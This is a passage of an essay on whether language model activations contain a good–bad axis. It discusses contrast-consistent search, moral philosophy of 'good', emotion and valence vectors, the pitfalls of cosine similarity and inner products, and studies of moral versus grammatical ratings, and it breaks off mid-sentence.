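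### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers ran into the same difficulty with truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without relying on human labels, which might be wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a yes–no question such as "Are cats mammals?" They wrote it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation vector for each version. From every "Yes" vector they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" vectors, and they did the same for "No", so that a probe couldn't simply detect the final word. They then trained the probe to give each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimising

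$$L=\left[p^{+}-(1-p^{-})\right]^2+\min\{p^{+},p^{-}\}^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of the probabilities is near 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

A good probe might give "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1 for the cats, making the first term 0 and the second 0.01. A reversed probe gives "Yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.9, and its loss is also 0.01. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish the probe that is right about cats from the one that is wrong. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this, and they scored the method using whichever labelling of the two ends gave the higher accuracy. Scored this way, it averaged 71.2% over five models and ten datasets, against 67.2% for taking the answers from the models' outputs.

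In an appendix, they suggested a way to tell the ends apart. If two statements land at opposite ends, one is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The end where the joint statement lands is the false one. This method depends on our knowing that "and" means *and*. An "and" statement is true only if both parts are true, and an "or" statement is false only if both parts are false, so swapping truth with falsehood throughout turns "and" into "or". A reader who couldn't tell those two words apart still couldn't tell which end was true. The method replaces thousands of labels with knowledge of one word, but that knowledge still comes from outside the geometry. It also has no obvious counterpart for value, because a good event and a bad one can be good on the whole, like winning the lottery and stubbing a toe, or bad on the whole, like getting a promotion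 and losing a leg.

In 1959, the philosopher Michael Dummett made a related point about truth. He thought part of the concept of truth is that we aim at it, and he compared truth with winning a game (Klempner, 2017, *Michael Dummett's 'Truth'*). Someone could learn to sort the final positions in chess into two groups without learning that players try to reach one group and not the other. The mirrored map of feelings similarly leaves out the fact that people seek delight and run away from terror.

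Contrast-consistent search has a more basic problem than telling the two ends apart, because any yes–no property of the questions can fit its loss perfectly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For example, a probe could set *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 for questions that contain the letter z, and do the reverse for questions that don't. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly 0, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they also tested the method on prompts about film reviews, adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. The method's accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and in a substantial share of runs the probe perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

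In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and included her opinion of each film, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was favourable. A researcher looking for a good–bad axis could likewise find a clear direction with "positive" at one end and "negative" at the other, label the ends correctly, and still have found only what some character in the prompt calls good.

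Later methods do better but still need outside help. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model search for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that it can predict from one another. The resulting labels were good enough to train a chatbot that scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. The labels are words that the model has seen many times in human writing, which is presumably how it gets them the right way round. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that no method they tried was reliable when some other feature stood out more than truth. On comments from a fact-checking website, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when prompted to judge accuracy. For the probes trained without labels, the researchers still chose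 the "true" end by checking which way round scored better against the correct answers.

### Whose labels, and how many

A handful of labelled examples that almost everyone agrees on, such as sunshine and death, is enough to settle which end of the axis is good. The people doing the labelling may still disagree about executions, eating meat or capitalism. That disagreement is a serious objection to using labels to place contested things on the axis, but it matters much less for choosing between the ends.

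Even when nobody disputes the labels, they settle which end of the axis is good only for the person reading it. If a researcher accidentally swapped "good" and "bad" in the spreadsheet of labels, the probe's direction would reverse, but the network would not change.

A few well-chosen examples might fix the positions of all the other concepts. People on an internet forum debated this idea for the human brain. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner claimed that genes probably can't wire in a fear of death directly, because they contain no information about where in a learning brain the concept of death will form. A commenter replied that genes might encode the relative distances between concepts, along with the locations of a few simple ones, such as something hot touching one's elbow. The distances would fix the whole map of concepts except for its rotation,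 and the simple concepts would fix the rotation.

Distances between points don't distinguish a map from its rotations or mirror images. In the map of four feelings, anchoring delight is enough, because every rearrangement that preserves the distances moves it. In general, two anchored points on a flat map still allow a flip across the line that joins them, so we need a third point off that line. A space of *n* dimensions can require *n* + 1 anchors, which would be 10,001 for a residual stream of 10,000 numbers. Far fewer are enough if the concepts of interest vary along only a few directions.

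Turner objected to the assumption that the distances are the same across brains. People born blind develop different functional areas, so their concept of a person would presumably form in a different relative position, yet they care about others just as sighted people do. The commenter answered that this evidence concerns the brain's physical layout, which may tell us little about how its concepts are arranged. That seems correct, but it doesn't show that the distances are shared. Turner estimated about a 3% chance that genes can access several concepts of this kind.

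Even if the commenter is right about where the concept of a hot elbow is, that doesn't show that a hot elbow is bad. For it to be bad, something has to connect the concept to pulling the arm away.

### A property in the world

Perhaps "good" refers to a property in the world, as "water" refers to a substance, and the good end of the axis is the end where that property is found. Labellers could then be wrong about which things are good, just as people can be wrong about which liquids are water.

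G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the classic objection to defining "good" in non-moral terms. Suppose someone defines "good" as "producing the most happiness". We can still sensibly ask whether something that produces the most happiness is good, whereas it would be silly to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the question would stay open for any such definition, and concluded that goodness isn't a natural property.

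Philosophers in the 1980s found a way around this. Water is H₂O, even though "H₂O" was never part of the word's meaning and people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O. Richard Boyd proposed that "good" likewise refers to whatever natural property causally regulates our use of the word, so that over time what people say about good things tends to become roughly true of that property. In an example from the blog post *moral twin earth* (2011), if happiness regulates our practice of praising actions, then "right" refers to producing the most happiness.

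Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons responded with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants are very like us and use "good" and "right" to praise people and to decide what to do, but a different property, such as respect for certain duties, regulates how they use these words. Suppose a visitor from Earth says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a local says it isn't. On Boyd's theory they are talking about different properties, so both could be speaking truly. This seems wrong because, unlike two people who use "water" for different liquids, the visitor and the local plainly disagree about whether to kill someone. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996) calls a theory "chauvinistic" if it ties the meaning of a word so closely to one group's usage that real disagreements disappear.

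Levy argues in *Moore on Twin Earth* that the Moral Twin Earth argument fails. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* lists two standard replies, which are to explain away the intuition that speakers on the two planets disagree or to revise the account of moral language. I find the intuition more convincing for language models than for imaginary planets. Suppose a model's use of "good" is regulated by whatever its human raters approved of, and the model then recommends something lethal. It would be odd to reply that the model is right in its own sense of "good" and that we don't disagree with it.

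Knowing what "good" refers to might not settle what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, grants that there are facts about what we ought to do and that we often know them. But there are also facts about what we "ought-twin" to do, which come from a slightly different property. If we ought to do something and ought-twin not to do it, we still have to decide which to go by. One reply is that our "ought" refers to a more natural property, one that matches a real division in the world. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund in which two communities apply "tasty" to different foods, and one community's word tracks a chemical element. It doesn't follow that that community has better taste. A realist can insist that knowing what we ought to do just is settling what to do, but Clarke-Doane thinks this makes the last step a commitment rather than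 more knowledge.

### Good of its kind

In 1956, Peter Geach doubted that there is any such thing as plain goodness. We can split "is a red car" into "is red" and "is a car", but we can't split "is a good burglar" into "is good" and "is a burglar", because a good burglar is good at burglary. "Good" therefore works more like "big", since a big flea is not a big thing. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* develops this idea into a reply to Horgan and Timmons that treats moral goodness as a relational property.

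Geach's point lets us orient some axes. We know from what knives and toys are for that sharpness is good in a kitchen knife and bad in a toy. The point is also a reason to be careful when reading a single axis off a network. A vector for "an excellent plan for killing everyone" might move towards the good end because the plan is excellent as a plan. Geach's point is less helpful for outcomes. The death of all humans isn't a defective example of some kind of thing, so we have to call it bad in another sense, such as bad *for* the people who die.

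### The part "good" plays in a decision

In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), Ralph Wedgwood proposes that a moral term's role in practical reasoning gives the term its meaning and determines which property, if any, it stands for. Roughly, someone who accepts that one option is better than another is committed to preferring it.

This deals with the mirrored map. Swapping the labels would describe a very different person, one who judges terror better than delight and is committed to preferring it. The same idea explains why the visitor to Moral Twin Earth and the local disagree. Their words play the same part in deciding whether to kill someone, even though different properties regulate the words' use.

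Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual role semantics and the reference of moral concepts*, agrees that an approach of this kind explains why moral concepts bear on action. But he thinks the most plausible version considers only the roles concepts play inside the head, including their links to desire-like states, and that this version fits poorly with the claim that moral concepts refer to robust properties.

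I think the main difficulty in applying this to a neural network is the word "committed". A person can be committed to preferring something and still not prefer it, as weak-willed people and hypocrites do. If the role of "good" consists of commitments, we can't determine it from a network's activations alone, because we would also need to know what the network should do. If the role consists only of tendencies, we can measure it, but then a network that reliably chose to hurt people would have hurting people at the good end of its axis. That would correctly describe what the network prefers, but not what it judges to be morally right.

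### Approach and avoidance

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, takes the second option and applies it to the brain. In *Valence & Normativity*, he proposes that one part of the brain produces thoughts and another assigns each thought a number, its valence. If "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, the thought stays and the person probably gets up. If it has negative valence, the brain replaces it with another thought, probably one that involves staying in bed. The brain can imagine both mornings equally well, so its ability to predict doesn't determine which one happens.

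Valence ultimately comes from innate drives, which are genetically built circuits that mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. The brain also learns from experience to guess the valence of new thoughts. If opening Twitter often leads to the pleasure of getting likes, the thought of opening Twitter starts to seem good.

On this account, good and bad differ in what the brain does with a thought next. The plus and minus signs are only notation. If an engineer reversed the sign of every valence and had the brain keep thoughts with negative valence instead of positive, the person would behave exactly the same way.

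Byrnes also distinguishes the valence of a plan from the valence of a concept. He and a friend mostly agree about economic policy, but "capitalism" sounds good to him and bad to the friend. He treats a concept's valence as a learned shortcut that makes plans involving the concept seem somewhat better or worse, not as a real judgment of anything. In his simple model, the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. The thought of avoiding traffic seems to be an exception, because it is pleasant even though traffic is unpleasant. Byrnes suggests that people mostly imagine the clear road, though he isn't sure of the details. So if a network's vector for "kill all humans" lies near unpleasant concepts, that may reflect only the valence of the topic.

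Byrnes himself raises the best objections to using valence as an anchor. A smoker who wants to quit finds a cigarette appealing when thinking about the taste and unappealing when thinking about who they want to be, so smoking has no single place on that smoker's axis. A mafioso may be proud of his "immorality" and so be drawn to things he calls immoral. Byrnes also sees no reason why following our drives should lead us to a true morality independent of them, if one exists, or why different people should reach the same conclusions. Approach and avoidance therefore indicate what is good according to a particular creature in a particular frame of mind.

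A language model has no hunger or pain, so something else would have to take the place of the drives. Pre-training doesn't directly supply a substitute, because it rewards accurate prediction equally whether the text describes a massacre or a picnic. But the two ends of the axis aren't interchangeable in the text. People in stories run out of burning buildings, and a base model that had delight and terror reversed would predict that they run in. Training would correct the many mistakes this caused. It should therefore push a base model to learn which end people approach, which can't be determined from distances alone.

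The model doesn't necessarily approach that end of the axis itself. It may predict a crowd frightened by a fire and the arsonist who set it equally well. In post-training, raters or automatic scoring start to reward some of the model's own responses over others. To find out which end the model favours, researchers therefore have to look at what it chooses, or at what it has learned to do for reward.

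## Building a good–bad axis and measuring what lies near it

Psychologists were placing words between good and bad long before anyone could read a network's activations. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum described a method they called the semantic differential. They asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as soft–hard, warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. With thirty scales, each word gets thirty average ratings, which make it a point in thirty-dimensional space.

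The scales overlap a great deal. For example, when people rate something as soft, they also tend to rate it as kind. Osgood and later researchers found that three dimensions capture much of the variation: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Different sets of axes can describe the same ratings, so researchers have to choose the axes and name them. *Ousiometrics* (2021) argues that power, danger and structure describe the same space of meanings better than Osgood's three dimensions do.

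Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's dimensions in language models. They used the embedding matrix, which is the table where a model looks up each token's starting vector before the first layer. For each of 28 scales they took ten pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and great–awful, and averaged the differences:

$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf{a}_j^{+}-\mathbf{a}_j^{-}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_j^{+}-\mathbf{a}_j^{-}\rVert}$$

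Here **a**⁺ and **a**⁻ are the vectors for the two words in a pair, and dividing each difference by its length gives every pair the same weight. The paper then takes the cosine between each scale's direction and the vectors for 301 words, and compares the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the scale. The bad–good scale contributed the most to the dimension that accounts for most of the variation across all 28 scales, in all three model sizes and in the survey.

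A good–bad axis is fairly easy to find in the vectors for single words. But "Kill all humans" is a phrase, and a model only combines its words in later layers. Researchers therefore need an axis in the residual stream to measure where the phrase falls between good and bad.

### From reference concepts to an axis

Researchers start by choosing reference concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, their model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote twelve stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. Using the same topics for every emotion matters because if all the sad stories were about hospitals, the vector for sadness would partly be a vector for hospitals.

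Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used existing text instead. They started from a collection of 211,225 short samples labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, and kept those with exactly one label. Such samples are messier than made-to-order stories, but they don't depend on the model's own idea of what a sad story is like. (Anthropic's researchers did read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the emotion was there.)

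The next step is a difference of means, as before, with a baseline **c** in place of the contrasting set:

$$\mathbf{v}_e=\frac{1}{|S_e|}\sum_{s\in S_e}\mathbf{h}(s)-\mathbf{c}$$

Here *S*ₑ is the set of texts for emotion *e*, and **h**(*s*) is the vector for one text. In the Anthropic study, **c** was the mean over all the emotions. Sun and colleagues took the activation at the last token and used the mean over the neutral texts as **c**. Their vector for fear therefore includes what emotional texts have in common, which the Anthropic vector leaves out.

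The vectors may still pick up things unrelated to emotion. To remove some of these, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most of what remains, and so on. They kept enough components to account for half the variation in the neutral text and removed them from each emotion vector:

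$$\mathbf{v}'_e=\mathbf{v}_e-\sum_i(\mathbf{v}_e\cdot\mathbf{u}_i)\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

Each **u** is one of those components, with length 1. Neutral text also varies in how good or bad its contents are, since a report can describe a working pump or a broken one, so this step may remove some of what the researcher is looking for. In this study, the step made little difference beyond reducing the noise from token to token, and the main findings held without it.

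Last, the researchers have to check the vectors on text they weren't built from. Sofroniew and colleagues searched a large collection of documents and found that each vector responded most strongly to passages expressing the emotion it represents. They also checked which words each vector makes more likely when it feeds directly into the model's output. For "sad", these included "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

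### What the emotion vectors show about valence

These steps produce 171 emotion vectors but not yet an axis. To find one, Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis again, this time to the emotion vectors. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation among them and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and roughly tracked arousal, or how intense an emotion is. An earlier study had collected human ratings for 45 of the same emotions. Positions on the first component correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

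Anthropic's researchers find this unsurprising. They think a much simpler model, or even the emotion words alone, might show a similar structure, and they treat the result as a sanity check on their vectors.

This result is also limited evidence about good and bad in general. Principal component analysis finds what varies most among its inputs. Emotions differ a lot in how pleasant they are, so pleasantness comes out first, as size might for a list of animals. Because the researchers sampled only emotion words, the 26% is a share of the differences among emotions. It doesn't show that valence is a major direction among all the concepts the model represents, or where an earthquake, a broken promise or a plan to kill everyone would fall. The pleasantness of an emotion is how it feels to the person who has it, so a torturer's glee belongs at the good end and his remorse at the bad end.

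Sun and colleagues went some way towards testing a broader range of concepts. They asked each model to rate the 27 emotion labels from −1 (extremely unpleasant) to +1 (extremely pleasant), and then looked for the direction that best reproduced the ratings. They fitted weights **β** on the first *k* principal components by ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

$$\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}=\arg\min_{\boldsymbol\beta}\;\lVert\mathbf{Z}\boldsymbol\beta-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\boldsymbol\beta\rVert^2,\qquad \mathbf{w}=\mathbf{U}_k\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}$$

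**Z** holds each emotion's position on the components, **y** holds the ratings, and **U**ₖ holds the components. The resulting **w** is the valence axis. It matched the ratings at 0.96 or 0.97 in all three models tested (one Llama model from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba). Using human ratings instead gave almost the same axis, with a cosine above 0.90 between the two at every layer.

The correlation of 0.97 is weak evidence, because the regression had only 27 ratings to fit and several components to fit them with. A test on 44,728 English words that people had rated for valence and arousal, few of which name emotions, provides better evidence. Positions on the valence axis correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 in the best layer, so the axis accounts for about half of the variation in those ratings. For arousal, the correlation fell from 0.87 on the labels to 0.23 on the words.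 Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on a situation, which a single word doesn't supply. The test on new words showed that a direction can fit its reference concepts well and still do badly on other words.

The valence axis also affects what the models write. When they continued neutral stories and answered factual questions, pushing their activations towards the pleasant end of the axis raised the valence of the text by 0.75 on a five-point scale, and pushing the other way lowered it by 0.73. Pushing in either direction also made the text more intense, probably because very pleasant and very unpleasant language tend to be intense. So the direction doesn't perfectly isolate valence, but it carries information about valence that the models use when they write.

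### Opposites are neighbours

Finding the reference concept closest to the thought of killing everyone, without using the axis, works badly for good and bad because opposites have so much in common.

The linguist M. Lynne Murphy defines antonyms as words that share all their contextually relevant properties except one. "Happy" and "sad" can both describe a person, a feeling or a day, so a model that learns from the words around them will give them similar vectors. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared thousands of words from lists of synonyms and antonyms in several embedding models, old and new. The cosines between synonyms had much the same distribution as those between antonyms.

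Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found something similar inside language models. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, cosine similarity barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms, even though the activations contained the information needed to tell them apart. They put pairs of words into sentences like "The word happy relates to sad" and trained a probe on the activations to classify how the two words were related. In Llama's best layer, the probe identified antonyms with 98% accuracy.

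That comparison is somewhat unfair to cosine similarity. The probe was trained on labelled examples and given both words in one sentence, while the cosines compared words that the model had read separately. Still, anyone who measures nearness between separately recorded concepts faces the same disadvantages as the cosine comparison.

The vectors for opposites have a negative cosine once we remove what they share. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) derives this for word vectors. Love and hate have similar vectors overall because both are emotions, but within the category of emotions, and under the paper's assumptions, one vector is proportional to minus the other. Similarly, in the Anthropic study, joy and sadness had a negative cosine after the researchers subtracted the mean emotion.

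### What to subtract

Suppose a layer has only three numbers per token, and gives the following vectors:

- delight: (10, 2, 0)
- dread: (10, −2, 0)
- a harmful act: (10, −1, 2)

All three vectors have the same first number. The second number tracks how pleasant something is, and the third might track whether someone is acting deliberately. The act has a cosine of 0.94 with delight and 0.98 with dread, while delight and dread have a cosine of 0.92 with each other. As in the earlier toy network, all the vectors lie on the same side of zero.

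This exaggerates what real networks do. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines between random activations of 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the model, at the layers it examined. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), the average for text in the middle layers of one model was 0.75. So a cosine of 0.9 with "death" may be no higher than the cosine with "stapler". *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured the cause in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, where the average vectors for different tokens form a cloud far from zero. In GPT-2's last layer, the cloud's centre is more than three times as far from zero as it is from a typical token's vector.

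Subtracting the centre (10, 0, 0), the average of delight and dread, changes the act's cosine with delight to −0.45 and its cosine with dread to +0.45. The act now looks moderately bad, which fits its second number.

The result depends on which average we subtract. Suppose our collection has seven texts about dread for every one about delight. Its average is (10, −1.5, 0), and measured from there the act is at (0, 0.5, 2). Its cosine is now +0.24 with delight and −0.24 with dread. The act appears on the good side because it is less unpleasant than most of the collection. A collection of war reporting could make a moderately harmful act appear good for the same reason.

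Using too few reference concepts causes a different problem. If we subtract the average of two vectors from each of them, the results always point in exactly opposite directions. Delight and dread would then have a cosine of −1, but so would any two unrelated concepts, such as a teaspoon and Norway. With 171 emotions this effect almost vanishes, so the negative cosine between joy and sadness in the Anthropic study is informative about how the model represents them.

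Subtracting the mean can also make a comparison worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's vectors for 169 demographic groups with survey data on how the groups differ. Subtracting the mean raised the correlation across all the groups from 0.19 to 0.30. But the study needed to compare groups of the same type, and for those comparisons it lowered the correlation in all three types tested, in one case from 0.46 to 0.38. Someone who wants to rank harmful acts should therefore check whether subtracting the mean helps among harmful acts, not only whether it helps separate them from harmless ones.

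Word frequency can also affect these measurements. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that, relative to human judgements, cosines in BERT, an older language model, understate how similar frequent words are to other words. "Good" and "bad" are among the most frequent evaluative words in English, so they may be poor reference points for a rare word like "omnicide".

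### What counts as an angle

Even with the right centre, a cosine depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles from coordinates. Most papers don't mention this choice. The ordinary dot product, which multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds the results, is one of many inner products, and a network's outputs may give no reason to prefer one over another.

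Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed how this can happen in simple recommender systems. Such a system predicts how much a user will like a film by taking the dot product of a user vector and a film vector. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. If we divide the first number in every film vector by ten and multiply the first number in every user vector by ten, every prediction stays the same. But the two films' vectors are now (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and their cosine is −0.98.

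Steck and colleagues proved that one common way of training these systems leaves the scaling arbitrary. It even permits a solution in which every film has a cosine of 0 with every other film. Another common way of training fixes the scaling, but nobody knows whether the resulting cosines are meaningful. The proofs cover only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

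The harmful act shows what is at stake. Keep (10, 0, 0) as the centre, and let the inner product also count products of the second and third coordinates:

$$\langle\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}\rangle=x_1y_1+x_2y_2+x_3y_3+0.6\,(x_2y_3+x_3y_2)$$

This amounts to drawing the second and third axes 53 degrees apart instead of 90. For the act (0, −1, 2) and delight (0, 2, 0), the ordinary dot product is −2 and the new term adds 2.4, for a total of 0.4. Under the new rule, the act has length √2.6 ≈ 1.61 and delight has length 2, so their cosine is 0.4/(2 × 1.61), or +0.12, and the act's cosine with dread is −0.12.

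| How we measure | Act and delight | Act and dread |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Centre at (10, 0, 0) | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| Centre at (10, −1.5, 0) | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Centre at (10, 0, 0), with the cross term of 0.6 | +0.12 | −0.12 |

Using distances instead of cosines doesn't help, because the result still depends on the rule. The act is closer to dread under the ordinary rule (2.2, versus 3.6 for delight) but closer to delight with the cross term (2.4, versus 2.7 for dread).

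Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, try to justify a particular inner product. They consider a language model's final step, in which the model takes the dot product of its last vector, λ, with a vector γ for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities. For any invertible matrix *A*,

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)\cdot(A\gamma)=\lambda\cdot\gamma$$

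so we can transform both sets of vectors without changing any of the model's predictions. The transformation does change the angles among the λ's and among the γ's. As with the films, the predictions alone don't determine which concepts are near each other.

Park and colleagues choose the transformation that makes the directions for two concepts perpendicular when the concepts can vary independently. For example, a text can be in English or French whether it is about a man or a woman, so the directions for language and sex should be perpendicular. They call the resulting inner product the causal inner product and estimate it by whitening, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. Their argument concerns only the final layer, whereas the emotion vectors came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

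The main evidence for this geometry was that the levels of a hierarchy (such as animal and mammal) had perpendicular directions, and sets of categories formed a regular shape called a simplex. A forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reran the analysis on other words. Joy and sadness were perpendicular, although we would expect them to be opposed. Categories that ChatGPT had filled with random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", were also perpendicular and formed simplices. According to the post, this happens because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular when there are thousands of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is 0.01 when *d* is 10,000.

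The nonsense words are a good control, and they show that perpendicular directions are weak evidence about meaning. The result for joy and sadness is less damaging, because their vectors can be perpendicular while a good–bad axis still runs between them. The vector for joy represents being about joy rather than anything else, and a text about staplers is about neither joy nor sadness. If the two vectors are perpendicular and both have length 1, the vector from sadness to joy has a cosine of 0.71 with joy and −0.71 with sadness.

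Kozlowski and colleagues object to whitening because people's judgements of what is kind, soft and good are correlated, so forcing the corresponding directions towards independence removes part of their meaning. When they whitened the embeddings, agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%.

They also found evidence that ordinary cosines are related to how a model behaves. They shifted the starting vector for a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful", then asked the model whether winter was more kind or cruel. The answer shifted towards "kind". Across pairs of scales, this side effect grew with the cosine between the two directions, reaching about ten percentage points for the closest pairs in the smallest model. A measure of nearness needs this kind of link to behaviour, but the test used vectors for single words at the start of the network. Researchers would have to repeat it at the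 layer where they want to place "kill all humans".

### Why a probe is safer

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them alone. If we replace every activation vector **x** with *A***x**, we can replace a probe's weights **w** with *A*⁻ᵀ**w**, and every score remains the same:

$$(A^{-\top}\mathbf{w})\cdot(A\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

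Ignoring the first coordinate, the harmful act is at (−1, 2), so a probe that measures pleasantness with weights (1, 0) gives it a score of −1. We can reproduce the inner product with the cross term by switching to new coordinates, in which a point (*a*, *b*) moves to (*a* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b*). The act moves to (0.2, 1.6), and the probe's weights become (1, −0.75). The act's score is 0.2 − 1.2, which is still −1. Delight still scores 2 and dread still scores −2, so the probe's scores stay the same even though the cosines changed sign.

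The difference-of-means vector, the arrow from dread to delight, is (4, 0) in both sets of coordinates. It points the same way as the probe's weights in the old coordinates but is 37 degrees away from them in the new ones. The arrow describes a movement from one point to another, while the probe is a rule for turning a point into a score. Because both are stored as lists of numbers, researchers often treat them as interchangeable, but Yao and colleagues point out that this assumes a particular inner product. Measuring the act's position by dropping a perpendicular onto the arrow also assumes one, and gives −1 in the old coordinates and +0.2 in the new ones.

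There is some reason to use the ordinary dot product in the residual stream. Most transformers divide each vector by roughly its own length before a layer processes it, and that length is computed from the ordinary dot product. Stretching the residual stream in one direction would therefore usually change what the model does, even if the later weights were adjusted to compensate. But ordinary angles may still not match differences in meaning, because the weights applied to the vector can magnify some directions and remove others.

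Angles are less meaningful in some other parts of a transformer. An attention head decides which earlier tokens to draw on by comparing a "query" vector for one token with "key" vectors for others. In the basic design, only the dot products between queries and keys matter, so we can use the same trick as with users and films to change the angles among the keys without changing anything the model does. If "kill" and "death" have similar keys, that may be an accident of the training run. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, but they say that researchers who want to draw a more general conclusion should show that the angles are stable across training runs.

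A probe only partly avoids the problem, because it has to be trained on labelled examples. If delight and dread are the only examples, weights of (1, 0) and (1, 1) both fit them perfectly, but (1, 1) would give the harmful act a score of +1. Researchers usually settle such ties with a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, and this penalty measures size with the ordinary dot product. It selects (1, 0) in both coordinate systems, but those weights score the act at −1 in the old coordinates and +0.2 in the new ones. More examples of delight and dread wouldn't help, since they all have zero as their third number. The researcher needs labelled examples that differ in that number, such as deliberate harms, accidents and deliberate kindnesses, so that the labels, rather than the penalty, can determine its weight.

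## Telling moral wrongness apart from other kinds of bad

Even if a probe is trained on well-chosen examples, a score far below zero for "kill all humans" doesn't establish that the network represents killing everyone as wrong. Accounts of wrong acts differ from accounts of right ones in other ways. They are unpleasant to read, many involve violence, and writers use harsher words for them. A probe that had learned any of these differences would give "kill all humans" a low score too. "Bad" can also describe clumsy sentences and cheap watches, and a thing can be good in one way and bad in another, like Geach's good burglar.

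Researchers can find out what a probe has learned by testing it on texts that describe something bad in one way but not in another. For example, finding a dead rat behind the cupboard is unpleasant, but nobody has done anything wrong. Pocketing a customer's overpayment at the end of a good day is wrong but fairly pleasant. In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff tried to separate moral value from hedonic value (pleasure and displeasure) in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Leshinskaya later worked on a larger study of whether language models distinguish between different kinds of good.

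### Good deeds and good grammar

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) compared moral goodness with grammatical correctness and with price. The researchers started with 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. They wrote each one in four versions with more and more mistakes, which gave 68 sentences. The last version of the kidney sentence is "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". For a second set of 68, they kept the grammar correct and added a background object at one of four price levels. In the kidney sentences, for example, the nurse at the operation wears a watch, ranging from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe.

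One group of people rated how moral the acts in the first set were, and another group rated the grammar of the sentences describing them. The average ratings correlated at only .05, so people rated sentences about immoral acts about as grammatical as sentences about moral ones.

When Cho and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, its ratings for morality and grammar correlated at .46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, while people rated it at 8.22. The model gave 9.29 for grammar to a sentence about spending one's retirement "saving" (missing the final *s*) on clean water, which people rated at 4.95.

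The confusion ran mostly one way. Qwen's moral ratings matched people's at .97 and hardly changed with the grammar. Its grammar ratings followed both the grammar and the morality. The same happened with price, as these correlations for a few of the models show:

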